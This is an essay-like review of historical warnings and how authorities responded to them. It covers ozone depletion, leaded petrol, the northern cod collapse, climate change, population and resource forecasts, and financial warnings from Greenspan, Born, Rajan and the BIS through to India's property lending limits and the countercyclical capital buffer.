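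DuPont also had commercial reasons for changing its position. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but only if governments restricted CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed company officials, conclude that the change resulted from a combination of this expectation, alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules. Profit alone would not explain the timing, because CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s and DuPont kept resisting regulation until 1986.

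Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after scientists had seen the damage to the ozone layer but before they had established its cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported at the time that the treaty froze CFC production at 1986 levels and then cut consumption by half, in two steps, before the end of the century. Almost immediately after the treaty's adoption, research flights over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide, a product of the ozone-destroying reaction, inside the ozone hole. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% there in winter.

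Less than a week later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although alternatives for the main uses were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. This was an unusually quick response to a vindicated warning. A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody needed to, because the company had committed to substitutes two years earlier and the proof only made it move faster. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

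The ozone layer is recovering, though slowly and unevenly. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds. It covered 10.5 million square miles at its widest, and could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

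The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to a 2022 assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery may take longer. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, which the treaty exempts on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade.

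Most of the harm was averted, so the evidence for it has to come from a model of a world without the treaty. In the model Newman and colleagues built in 2009, CFC production grew by 3% a year and two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The growth rate is an assumption, but the chemistry is now well tested. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they did not foresee the ozone hole, so their warning was vindicated in a looser sense than people often suppose.

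### Lead in petrol

American oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called industry and health experts to a one-day conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, gave the most far-sighted warning. He expected the public to be poisoned so gradually that nearly every car would be running on leaded petrol before anyone noticed.

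People had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system, but in 1925 nobody had measured the long-term effects of small doses from exhaust fumes. The manufacturers argued that the workers' deaths were a fixable problem of factory safety, and one executive called the lead additive an apparent gift of God. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 men over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended that the government pay for further studies, but the government did not. According to the European Environment Agency, an equally effective alcohol additive was available, and experts judged it cleaner.

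For the next four decades nearly all the research came from the industry or from scientists it funded, chiefly the toxicologist Robert Kehoe. Kehoe found lead in people who had little contact with cars and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while dating the Earth, argued that the levels Kehoe considered normal were typical only of people living in a polluted world, whose bodies held perhaps a hundred times the natural amount.

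The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* quotes Patterson's testimony to a Senate hearing the following year. He said health agencies were committing "a direct abrogation and violation of the duties" they owed when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. His complaint was partly practical, because officials who wanted to check the 1925 warning had only the manufacturers' data and could conclude very little from the lack of evidence of harm.

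The first costly measures came in the 1970s, and only some of them were a response to the warning. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins these converters, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol on health grounds. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving that petrol had harmed anyone.

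Strong evidence soon followed. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman compared schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns by the amount of lead in their shed baby teeth. After adjusting for family background, he found that those with the most lead scored about four points lower on an IQ test than those with the least. National surveys then found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in leaded petrol sales. In 1985 the EPA ordered a further cut of about 90% in the lead content of petrol, and in 1996 the US banned leaded petrol for road vehicles. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

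Vindication clearly influenced the regulators, who issued their strictest rule after the blood surveys. The manufacturers fought the rules at home and kept selling the additive abroad. Needleman, a participant in these events, co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter on lead, but the evidence that children's blood lead fell after the phase-out does not depend on a participant's account. The 1925 warning did not protect people who grew up between the 1920s and the 1980s.

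### Northern cod

In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, shut out most of the foreign trawlers that had depleted the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, and expected the stock to recover. Each year government scientists advised a quota meant to let the fleet take about a fifth of the catchable fish. By the mid-1980s inshore fishers, who used traps and small boats, were complaining that their catches were falling and the fish were getting smaller. In 1986 their association commissioned three biologists at Memorial University, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, who concluded that the government was overestimating the stock and that boats were taking far more than the intended share.

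Officials had reasons to doubt this. Inshore catches vary with water temperature, because cod stay offshore when the coastal water is too cold. Inshore fishers also competed with the offshore trawlers for quota and stood to gain from a cut in the trawlers' share. The trawlers were still catching plenty of fish per hour, which the scientists used as a sign of abundance. They did not allow enough for cod bunching together as their numbers fall, or for crews getting better at finding them, both of which can keep catch rates high while the stock shrinks. The government's own survey in 1986 also happened to give an unusually high result.

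Early in 1989, the scientists changed their minds after new data and a revised method showed that the fleet had been taking about twice the intended share for years. Their usual rule implied a 53% cut in the catch, from the 266,000 tonnes allowed in 1988 to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, cut the quota by 12%, to 235,000 tonnes. Ministers openly said they had rejected a larger cut because it would close fish plants in towns that had no other employer.

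Siddon also appointed an independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University. In 1990 the panel confirmed that the stock was in trouble and urged the government to reduce fishing sharply. The quotas for that year and the next were still above 185,000 tonnes. In February 1992 the government finally cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes, roughly what its scientists had advised three years earlier. By then too few fish were left to catch. On 2 July 1992 John Crosbie, now fisheries minister, closed the fishery for what was meant to be two years.

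The closure put about 30,000 people out of work, in what was then the largest mass layoff in Canadian history. By then the spawning stock had fallen to about 1% of its former size. Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed, though most attribute more of the collapse to overfishing. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, after 32 years, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, about a fifteenth of the 1988 quota.

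By 1989 the minister's own scientists had warned him and recommended a specific catch limit, but he set a quota nearly twice as high. Disbelief among the people in charge may explain why the warning failed in 1986, but it does not easily explain the 1989 decision. A deep cut would have hurt identifiable towns at once, while a collapse would do more harm but was uncertain and some years off.

### Global warming

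Scientists worked out in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. The warning took its modern form in 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The foreword to the panel's report cautioned that waiting to see might mean waiting until it was too late. At the time, there was no clear warming trend, and some researchers had recently discussed whether the climate was cooling.

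James Black, a senior scientist at the oil company Exxon, briefed its management on the risk of climate change in 1977 and wrote the following year that there might be five to ten years before hard decisions about energy became critical. Exxon responded at first by doing research. It fitted a tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the sea and air, and its scientists ran climate models and published the results.

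In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared these projections with the warming that followed. They used every temperature forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. The forecasts averaged 0.20 degrees of warming per decade, about what occurred. Exxon's scientists had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, which was roughly correct.

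The company's public statements were very different. In 1989 Exxon helped found the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against limits on emissions. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that temperatures in the middle of the next century would hardly depend on whether governments acted immediately or 20 years later. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone and says that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists.

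Supran and colleagues found that Exxon's forecasts were accurate, but no one at the company could have known that in 1982. Several of the forecasts reproduced the work of outside researchers, so Exxon had no secret knowledge that academics lacked. Its managers could have known, however, that their own scientists agreed with the academics. That removes one common excuse for ignoring a warning, that it comes from outsiders who do not understand the business.

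James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 projection ran too warm, gave the public warning on 23 June of that year. He told a US Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. Many climatologists thought this was premature, even if they expected him to be proved right. Governments responded quickly, setting up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the same year and signing a framework treaty in 1992 that contained no binding emissions cuts.

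Costly action was slower and smaller. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, at a very low rate, and Sweden introduced a higher one in 1991. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. By 2024 the world was emitting over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990, and 2024 was the first year to average more than 1.5°C above the late nineteenth century.

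The forecast of warming has been vindicated, and some of the predicted harms, such as more severe heatwaves, have arrived. The gravest ones, such as the collapse of the major ice sheets, may or may not follow, depending partly on what governments do next. In 1997, when many people hoped to copy the Montreal Protocol, Maxwell and Briscoe anticipated the difficulty of doing so for climate change. A handful of chemical companies could profit from replacing CFCs, while the cost was spread over everyone who bought a refrigerator. Acting on fossil fuels would instead concentrate the costs on powerful industries and disperse the benefits.

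### *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes governments began. The fear was reasonable, because the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than ever before, and India had needed huge shipments of American grain after droughts in 1965 and 1966.

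Critics replied that farmers could grow much more food, and many already were. India had a record wheat harvest the year the book appeared, thanks partly to high-yielding varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico. Terrible famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia and other countries in the 1970s, but they killed a few million people at most. Since 1968, the world's population has grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and the average person now has more to eat.

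Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s failed. His defenders sometimes say that the new crops and the spread of birth control averted the famine, but he had said that no crash programme could prevent it. The crops were not a response to his warning either, since Borlaug began work in the 1940s. Acting on such fears could also do great harm. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government carried out about eight million sterilisations, many of them forced. Ehrlich's book did not cause that policy, but the widespread belief that population growth was an emergency helped to justify it.

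The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich was wrong about resources as well, and in 1980 offered him a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If growing demand made the metals scarcer, their prices should rise. After ten years, the loser would pay the change in the basket's value, adjusted for inflation. The world's population grew by more than 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The basket lost about 58% of its value, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

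One decade of metal prices is far too little evidence to judge environmental warnings in general, though many people took the bet that way. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran it in 2010 for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Simon picked a good time to bet, because metal prices were high in 1980 and a recession followed. The bet also didn't measure pollution or climate. Ehrlich later proposed a second bet on measures such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest, but Simon declined, preferring to bet on human welfare.

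*The Limits to Growth* (1972), often mentioned together with Ehrlich's book, made a different kind of claim. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens built World3, a computer model of how population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. In the "standard run", with no major change in policy, industry uses up the easily reached resources and has to use more and more of its output to extract the rest, leaving too little for investment. Food production then declines, and population falls sharply before 2100. Doubling the initial resources lets growth continue for longer, but pollution then causes a collapse. In other runs, with early limits on population and industry, the model reaches a stable state.

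Economists attacked the model at once. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that its closely related predecessor used hardly any data and left out prices, which encourage people to save a scarce material or replace it. A group at the University of Sussex showed that the model no longer predicted collapse if technology improved resource supply and pollution control by a small percentage every year. The modellers answered that such improvement could not continue for ever at no cost. Neither side could prove its case, because the dispute was about how inventive people would be over the next century.

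For years, critics also claimed, mistakenly, that the book had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found any more. The same table includes longer times for reserves five times as large.

World3 has matched later data better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner found in 2008 that the first 30 years had followed the standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington updated the comparison in 2021, using a later version of the model, and found that two scenarios fitted best. One assumes larger resources and ends in collapse. The other assumes very rapid technological progress, and output declines somewhat but does not collapse. The scenarios hardly differ until about 2020, so half a century of good agreement cannot show which of them the world is following.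 The warning in *The Limits to Growth* has been neither vindicated nor refuted, although many economists believe it failed.

### The European Environment Agency's late lessons

The largest collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. The first has 14 case studies, on subjects including asbestos, CFCs, fisheries and mad cow disease. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons followed. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the gap between warning and effective action was often decades and in some cases more than a century. By that measure, the four years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the American aerosol ban were remarkably short, while the half-century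 for lead was ordinary.

The editors drew twelve lessons. Regulators should allow for dangers nobody has thought of, pay for long-term monitoring, look for gaps in the science, and get specialists in different fields to talk to one another. When they assess a product, they should consider how people really use it, question its claimed benefits as well as its risks, and compare it with alternatives. They should listen to workers and local people, take account of different groups' values, and stay independent of the industries they regulate. They should also remove institutional obstacles to learning and action, and avoid "paralysis by analysis" by reducing potential harm when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

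The histories above give some support to several of these lessons. The cod fishers had local knowledge that the official method missed, and the regulators of leaded petrol lacked independent research. The first lesson, about unknown dangers, fits CFCs especially well. Before 1974 no risk assessment could have included ozone loss, because nobody had imagined it. The agency argues that regulators could still have noticed that the chemicals were new, lasted a very long time and spread everywhere, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away.

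The second volume brought the number of case studies to 34, and in five of them governments took precautions, such as Europe's ban on hormones in cattle feed and France's on the pesticide Gaucho. In a few others, regulators acted promptly once there were human victims. They controlled a hormone drug, an industrial chemical and a pesticide, each after between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer or of damaged sperm production. Five in 34 is not an estimate of how often governments heed warnings, because the editors and their advisers mostly chose warnings that had gone unheeded. Many authors had also been involved in the events they described.

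The warning proved right in nearly all of the cases, so the lessons have never been tested on telling true warnings from false ones. The second volume began to address this by analysing alleged false alarms, but the agency did not test the twelve lessons, by then 12 years old, against that analysis. *The Population Bomb* would make a hard test. Ehrlich was a well-qualified scientist who warned of a grave danger, population figures and a recent food crisis supported him, and the harm, if it came, would be irreversible. An official in 1968 who followed the twelfth lesson would have found reasonable grounds for concern. The lesson would not have helped that official choose between crop research, which was worth funding even if Ehrlich was wrong, and a sterilisation campaign, which was not.

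## How financial warnings were handled at the time

Acting on a warning too early tends to do more harm in finance than in environmental policy. A government that tightens pollution rules a few years too soon pays for cleaner equipment earlier than it had to. An investor who sells too soon misses the gains that others make, and a central banker who raises interest rates to stop a boom may put people out of work without ever being able to show that the increase prevented anything. This explains much, but not all, of how financial warnings were handled in the 1990s and 2000s.

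### Irrational exuberance

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave a lecture in Washington called *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*. Most of it was about the history of American money, but near the end he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high, leaving them open to a long decline like Japan's. American shares had risen by more than 60% in two years, according to BloombergQuint's *Greenspan’s Irrational Exuberance Looks Entrenched, 20 Years On*.

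Greenspan's 1996 remarks were barely a warning, since he gave no probability and asked nobody to do anything. He said that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatened production, jobs or stable prices, and that the crash of 1987 had done the economy little harm. Investors still took his remarks as a warning. An economist quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought Greenspan was looking ahead, because if the Dow Jones index reached 8,000 by the spring, he would be unable to raise interest rates without causing a crash. The Dow passed 8,000 in July 1997.

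The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.64% the day after Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech in 1996. Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, calculates that American shares then returned another 114%, including dividends, by their peak in March 2000. Even at the lowest point of the crash that followed, in October 2002, the S&P 500 closed at 777, above its close of 744 on the day of the speech. The Nasdaq index, which has more technology companies, did fall below its 1996 level. After inflation, it was still 21% below that level in February 2009, according to R Street's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*. Whether the speech was right therefore depends on which shares are considered and over what period.

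The Fed had one tool aimed directly at share prices. Since 1974 it had required anyone buying shares with borrowed money to put up at least half the price in cash, and it could have raised this *margin requirement*. The idea came up at a closed meeting in September 1996, where Lawrence Lindsey, a Fed governor, argued it was better to burst a bubble while it was small. Greenspan agreed there was a bubble problem. He said that raising the margin requirement would certainly get rid of it, but that he was not sure what else it would do.

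Greenspan later gave nearly the opposite reason in public for leaving margin requirements alone. He said that research had found they had little lasting effect on share prices, and that stricter requirements would mainly burden small investors, who had fewer other ways to borrow. This had some merit, because margin loans came to less than 2% of the value of American shares even at the peak. But it is hard to reconcile with the transcript of the closed meeting in 1996, which suggests that Greenspan worried about the damage a sudden fall in share prices might do when the economy was growing well and inflation was low.

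The economist Robert Shiller had been more definite. In an essay of July 1996, he compared share prices with companies' average earnings over the previous ten years and concluded that long-run investors should stay out of the market for the next decade. In early December, two days before Greenspan's speech, he made his case to the Fed's board. Partly by luck, his book *Irrational Exuberance* came out in March 2000, the month that prices peaked, and it made him famous for predicting the crash. But the S&P 500 nearly doubled in the ten years after his essay, despite the crash.

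The second edition, in 2005, added a warning about American house prices. Although Shiller's first warning had come true, regulators did not issue guidance on the riskiest kinds of mortgage until the autumn of 2006, after prices had peaked, and the guidance was not binding. One reason may be that the earlier crash had done limited harm, which made the new warning seem less urgent to the Fed. The recession of 2001 was short and mild, and in January 2004 Greenspan said that the Fed's policy of dealing with the consequences of the bubble, rather than the bubble itself, had been successful.

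### Brooksley Born and Long-Term Capital Management

*Derivatives* are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. By the late 1990s banks were trading enormous amounts of them outside exchanges, and no regulator could see who owed what to whom. Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the small federal agency that supervises futures exchanges. In a paper published on 7 May 1998, the agency asked whether this market needed rules on disclosure, record-keeping and capital, but did not propose any.

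On the same day, Greenspan, the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, issued a joint statement expressing grave concern. They had a serious legal argument. Under the law of the time, a futures contract made outside an exchange could be void. If Born's agency even hinted that private derivatives were futures, a company losing money on one might refuse to pay, and contracts worth trillions of dollars would be in doubt. They also believed that large banks could look after themselves, and that the business would move to London if the US government made it difficult.

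Within five months, the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management tested that belief. The Connecticut hedge fund's partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and had borrowed roughly $125 billion, and its derivatives had a face value of more than $1 trillion. It had mostly bet that small gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close. When Russia defaulted in August, frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds and the gaps widened. The fund lost over 40% of its capital that month. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a disorderly failure would freeze markets, so it arranged a meeting on 23 September at which 14 banks and brokers agreed to put $3.6 billion into the fund.

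This was a warning shot, and it vindicated part of what Born had said. None of the fund's lenders had known how much it owed the others, and no regulator had known either. On 1 October, Born told a congressional committee that the episode should be a wake-up call.

Contrary to what Born wanted, Congress passed a law that same month stopping her agency from issuing any new rule on private derivatives for about six months. She left office in mid-1999. That November the President's Working Group, made up of the heads of the financial regulators, recommended exempting most derivatives traded between large institutions. Congress exempted them in December 2000 in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act.

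This episode is a fairly direct test of whether partial vindication changes policy. The proposal was already on the table, the people who had opposed it were still in office, and the incident came soon enough for everyone to remember the argument. The opponents did not change their position, but they were not simply ignoring the evidence, which could be read in more than one way. In April 1999 the Working Group, with Born still a member, blamed the near-collapse mainly on excessive borrowing and careless lending by banks, which suggested that the remedy was better lending and more disclosure by hedge funds. Congress did not pass the disclosure law that the group suggested either. The rescue had also cost taxpayers nothing, and share prices were at new highs by the end of the year, so people who already believed that the private market could cope with a shock could see the episode as support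 for their view.

In September 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG. The company had used private derivatives called credit default swaps to insure nearly $80 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages, without setting aside enough money to pay claims. Government support eventually reached as much as $182 billion. In 2010 Congress required most standard derivatives to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect deposits from both. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the law of 2000 was a turning point on the way to the crisis, but its Republican members dissented.

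It is uncertain how much Born's proposal would have prevented. The market for credit default swaps was tiny in 1998, and a rule written then might not have covered them properly. The banks' losses on mortgages would have been severe even without derivatives. But she had identified a market in which nobody could see who was exposed, and this was one reason banks stopped trusting each other in 2008.

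### Jackson Hole, 2005

Central bankers meet every August at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The 2005 meeting celebrated the career of Greenspan, who was about to retire. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented a paper entitled *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He had expected the answer to be no.

Rajan argued that fund managers benefit from taking risks that rarely materialise, because they earn bonuses in good years and do not have to repay them in bad ones. Suppose a manager insures bonds against default for a premium of 2% a year, when there is a 4% chance each year of losing 60% of their value. The expected loss is 2.4% a year, so the business loses money on average. Yet there is about a two-in-three chance of no default in ten years, in which case the manager appears highly successful throughout. Managers also have a reason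 to copy one another, because they are less likely to lose their jobs if they fail along with everyone else. Rajan thought that banks had sold off their simplest risks and kept the more complicated ones. If losses came, banks might doubt each other's soundness and stop lending to each other, which could lead to a full-blown crisis. He suggested requiring managers to keep part of their pay in the funds they ran.

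The replies to Rajan's paper were mostly hostile. Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, defended the view, associated with Greenspan, that new financial products spread risk among more people and so made banks less likely to worsen a shock. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise slightly Luddite. He compared finance to air travel, which relies on a complicated system that occasionally fails badly but is much safer overall than travelling by horse. However, the economist Hyun Song Shin commented favourably, and Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, defended the paper's point about pay.

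Summers's comparison with air travel was reasonable in some respects. American banks had come through a share crash and a recession in good shape, and Rajan had no data showing that the danger was large. But air travel is safe partly because an independent agency investigates every crash and can ground a whole fleet, and because pilots face the same risks as their passengers. Rajan complained that managers of other people's money did not share their clients' risks.

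In 2007 banks stopped lending to each other, roughly through the mechanism Rajan had described two years earlier. He had not singled out American mortgages, and he had expected banks to hold mainly the riskiest slices of the loans they packaged, when many of the heaviest losses came from slices that rating agencies had called almost perfectly safe. Nobody could have worked out from his 2005 paper which institutions would fail, or when. A regulator could have acted on his warning about bonuses without knowing either, but no major regulator did until after the crisis.

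### The Bank for International Settlements

William White and Claudio Borio, economists at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, had been making a broader argument for longer. Central banks own the institution and use it as a meeting place and research centre. In a paper for the 2003 Jackson Hole meeting, White and Borio argued that low inflation could hide a dangerous boom. When consumer prices are steady, central banks keep interest rates low, and people borrow to buy houses and shares. These then rise in price and serve as security for more borrowing. In 2002 Borio and Philip Lowe had shown that a banking crisis often followed when credit and asset prices were both far above their usual trends. The 40% figure for credit booms comes from later work on the same combination.

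White wanted central banks to raise interest rates in such a boom even if inflation was low. The best-known objection came from Ben Bernanke, who would succeed Greenspan at the Fed, and the economist Mark Gertler. They argued that nobody can reliably identify a bubble and that interest rates are a blunt tool against one. A small rise will not deter someone who expects house prices to go up by 10%, while a rise large enough to do so will hurt employers across the country. Even people who shared White's worries would therefore have needed strong evidence of a bubble before adopting his remedy. In many countries, less disruptive remedies, such as limits on mortgage lending, were the responsibility of other agencies or of nobody.

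In its annual report of June 2007, the Bank for International Settlements pointed out that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression or Japan's crisis, and that both had followed periods of strong growth with low inflation. The first serious trouble in the credit markets began within weeks. The Bank had been publishing similar warnings for four years, and the governors of the world's central banks could read them, but the Bank had no power over the central banks, which owned it.

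White and Borio deserve their reputation, but the later record of the Bank for International Settlements is less impressive. In June 2011 it called for higher interest rates around the world, partly to contain inflation. Inflation in the rich countries then fell, and for most of the decade central banks struggled to raise it to their targets. The European Central Bank, which had begun raising rates that April, started cutting them before the end of the year. A central banker who had learned from 2008 to trust the Bank's economists would have raised rates at the wrong time.

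### Inside the IMF and the Irish banks

Rajan was the most senior economist at the IMF, the institution whose job was to warn governments. Yet the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Fund's board rather than its management, found in 2011 that his paper had not influenced even the Fund's own programme of work or its main publications. In April 2006 the Fund's report on financial stability still said that banks had made the financial system more resilient by spreading credit risk. The Fund's staff praised the American and British systems and recommended similar methods to other countries.

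The evaluators blamed several things. Most of the staff were economists with similar training, who believed that large rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis and that markets would correct themselves. Staff who studied whole economies seldom worked with those who studied banks. Some staff thought that contradicting the prevailing view could hurt their careers, or that the Fund's management would not support them against a powerful member government. The United States did not agree to a full IMF examination of its financial system until after the crisis had begun. The Fund did publish some warnings, but they were general, did not estimate the possible losses, and appeared alongside an optimistic forecast.

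The evaluators wrote after the crisis, and hindsight makes disagreement look like a failure to see the danger. Still, several of their findings come from documents written at the time, and the evidence that the Fund was indifferent to its own chief economist does not depend on anyone's memory.

A study of Irish banks suggests that knowing about a danger may not be enough to make people act on it. Ireland's property boom ended in 2007, and rescuing the country's banks cost the state about €64 billion, well over a third of a year's national output. For the study, Pablo Martin de Holan, of the French business school HEC Paris, and three co-authors interviewed senior bankers and went through thousands of documents. In the HEC Stories interview *Why do companies ignore the signs of an impending crisis?* he said that many top executives "knew" something was going to happen and did nothing about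 it.

He gives three explanations that apply to much more than banking. Employees who wanted this year's bonus had no reason to care about signs that next year would be terrible. Companies had no channel for raising an alarm, and nobody likes the person who brings bad news. And when managers were unsure what to do, they watched their rivals. Anglo Irish Bank had grown very quickly by lending to property developers, and larger banks that were losing business to it began to lend in the same way. A bank that held back alone would immediately have lost customers and annoyed its shareholders, without preventing the crash.

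The claim that the executives knew needs some caution, because bankers who talk after a crash are subject to the same hindsight bias as Fischhoff's students, and some may prefer to be remembered as cynical rather than foolish. Memos written before the crash are better evidence, but the study covered only banks in one country during one boom, and managers in booms that ended harmlessly may have written equally worried memos. Ireland did have at least one clear public warning. In 2007 Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, compared earlier housing booms in rich countries and predicted that Irish house prices could fall by 40% to 60% after inflation. They fell by about half. In the summer of 2007 the prime minister, Bertie Ahern, complained of people who sat on the sidelines moaning about the economy, and asked why they did not commit suicide. He apologised for the remark.

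### India's limits on property lending

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, acted on a worry about property. In the mid-2000s, bank lending was growing by around 30% a year, and lending on property was growing even faster. The governor, Y. V. Reddy, did not claim to know whether there was a bubble, but he thought banks were taking on too much property risk and made it more expensive for them to lend on property.

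Indian banks needed capital, or shareholders' money, equal to at least 9% of their loans, with each loan weighted for risk. The Reserve Bank raised the weight on home loans from 50% to 75% at the end of 2004. It raised the weight on commercial property loans from 100% to 125% in July 2005 and to 150% in May 2006, so a 100-rupee loan that had required 9 rupees of capital now required 13.5. Between late 2005 and January 2007, it also raised the amount that banks had to set aside in advance against losses on such a loan from 0.25 rupees to 2.

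Borrowers would hardly have noticed the change in capital. If shareholders expect to earn ten percentage points a year more than depositors, an extra 4.5 rupees of capital per 100 rupees lent adds about 0.45 percentage points to the annual cost of the loan. This would not discourage a developer who expected land prices to rise by a fifth. The main benefit was that banks had more capital to absorb losses if developers failed to repay.

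Banks and developers complained about the cost, and the finance ministry, which wanted faster growth, often disagreed with Reddy. Many economists considered the Reserve Bank far too cautious in general. In 2008 a government-appointed committee chaired by Rajan called for India to loosen many of its financial controls. Opinion changed quickly after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, and the American economist Joseph Stiglitz was among those who cited Reddy as a model. Several Indian developers got into serious difficulty, but no large bank failed. In November the Reserve Bank returned the weight on commercial property loans to 100% and lowered the loss provisions so that banks could keep lending.

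It is unclear whether the measures saved India's banks, because there are many other possible explanations. Indian banks owned very few American mortgage securities. The state owned most of the banking system, and depositors trusted it. Banks had to keep about a quarter of their deposits in government bonds and similar assets, and there were controls on borrowing from abroad. The Reserve Bank had also been raising interest rates throughout the period, which would have slowed property lending anyway. Isolating the effect of the property rules would require a similar country without them. The rules also did not make Indian banks safe in general. In the 2010s the banks had huge losses on loans to industry and infrastructure, many of them made during these same boom years, and by 2018 more than 11% of all their loans had gone bad.

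The episode is better evidence about how a warning gets acted on. Reddy had legal authority over the banks, so unlike Born, he did not need to persuade a legislature or other regulators. The downsides of his measures were small enough to make them worth taking even at a fairly low probability of harm, and the measures were easy to reverse if he was wrong. White's proposal to raise interest rates for the whole economy had neither advantage.

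### The countercyclical capital buffer

After the crisis, regulators tried to make this kind of response routine, so that it would depend less on a stubborn governor. In December 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and may use when losses arrive.

The guide for setting the countercyclical capital buffer came largely from the work of Borio and his colleagues. A regulator takes total credit to households and companies as a percentage of national income and subtracts that percentage's long-run trend. If this gap is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is zero. Above that, the buffer rises in a straight line until it reaches 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%, so a bank with £100 billion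 of risk-weighted assets would have to hold another £1.25 billion of capital.

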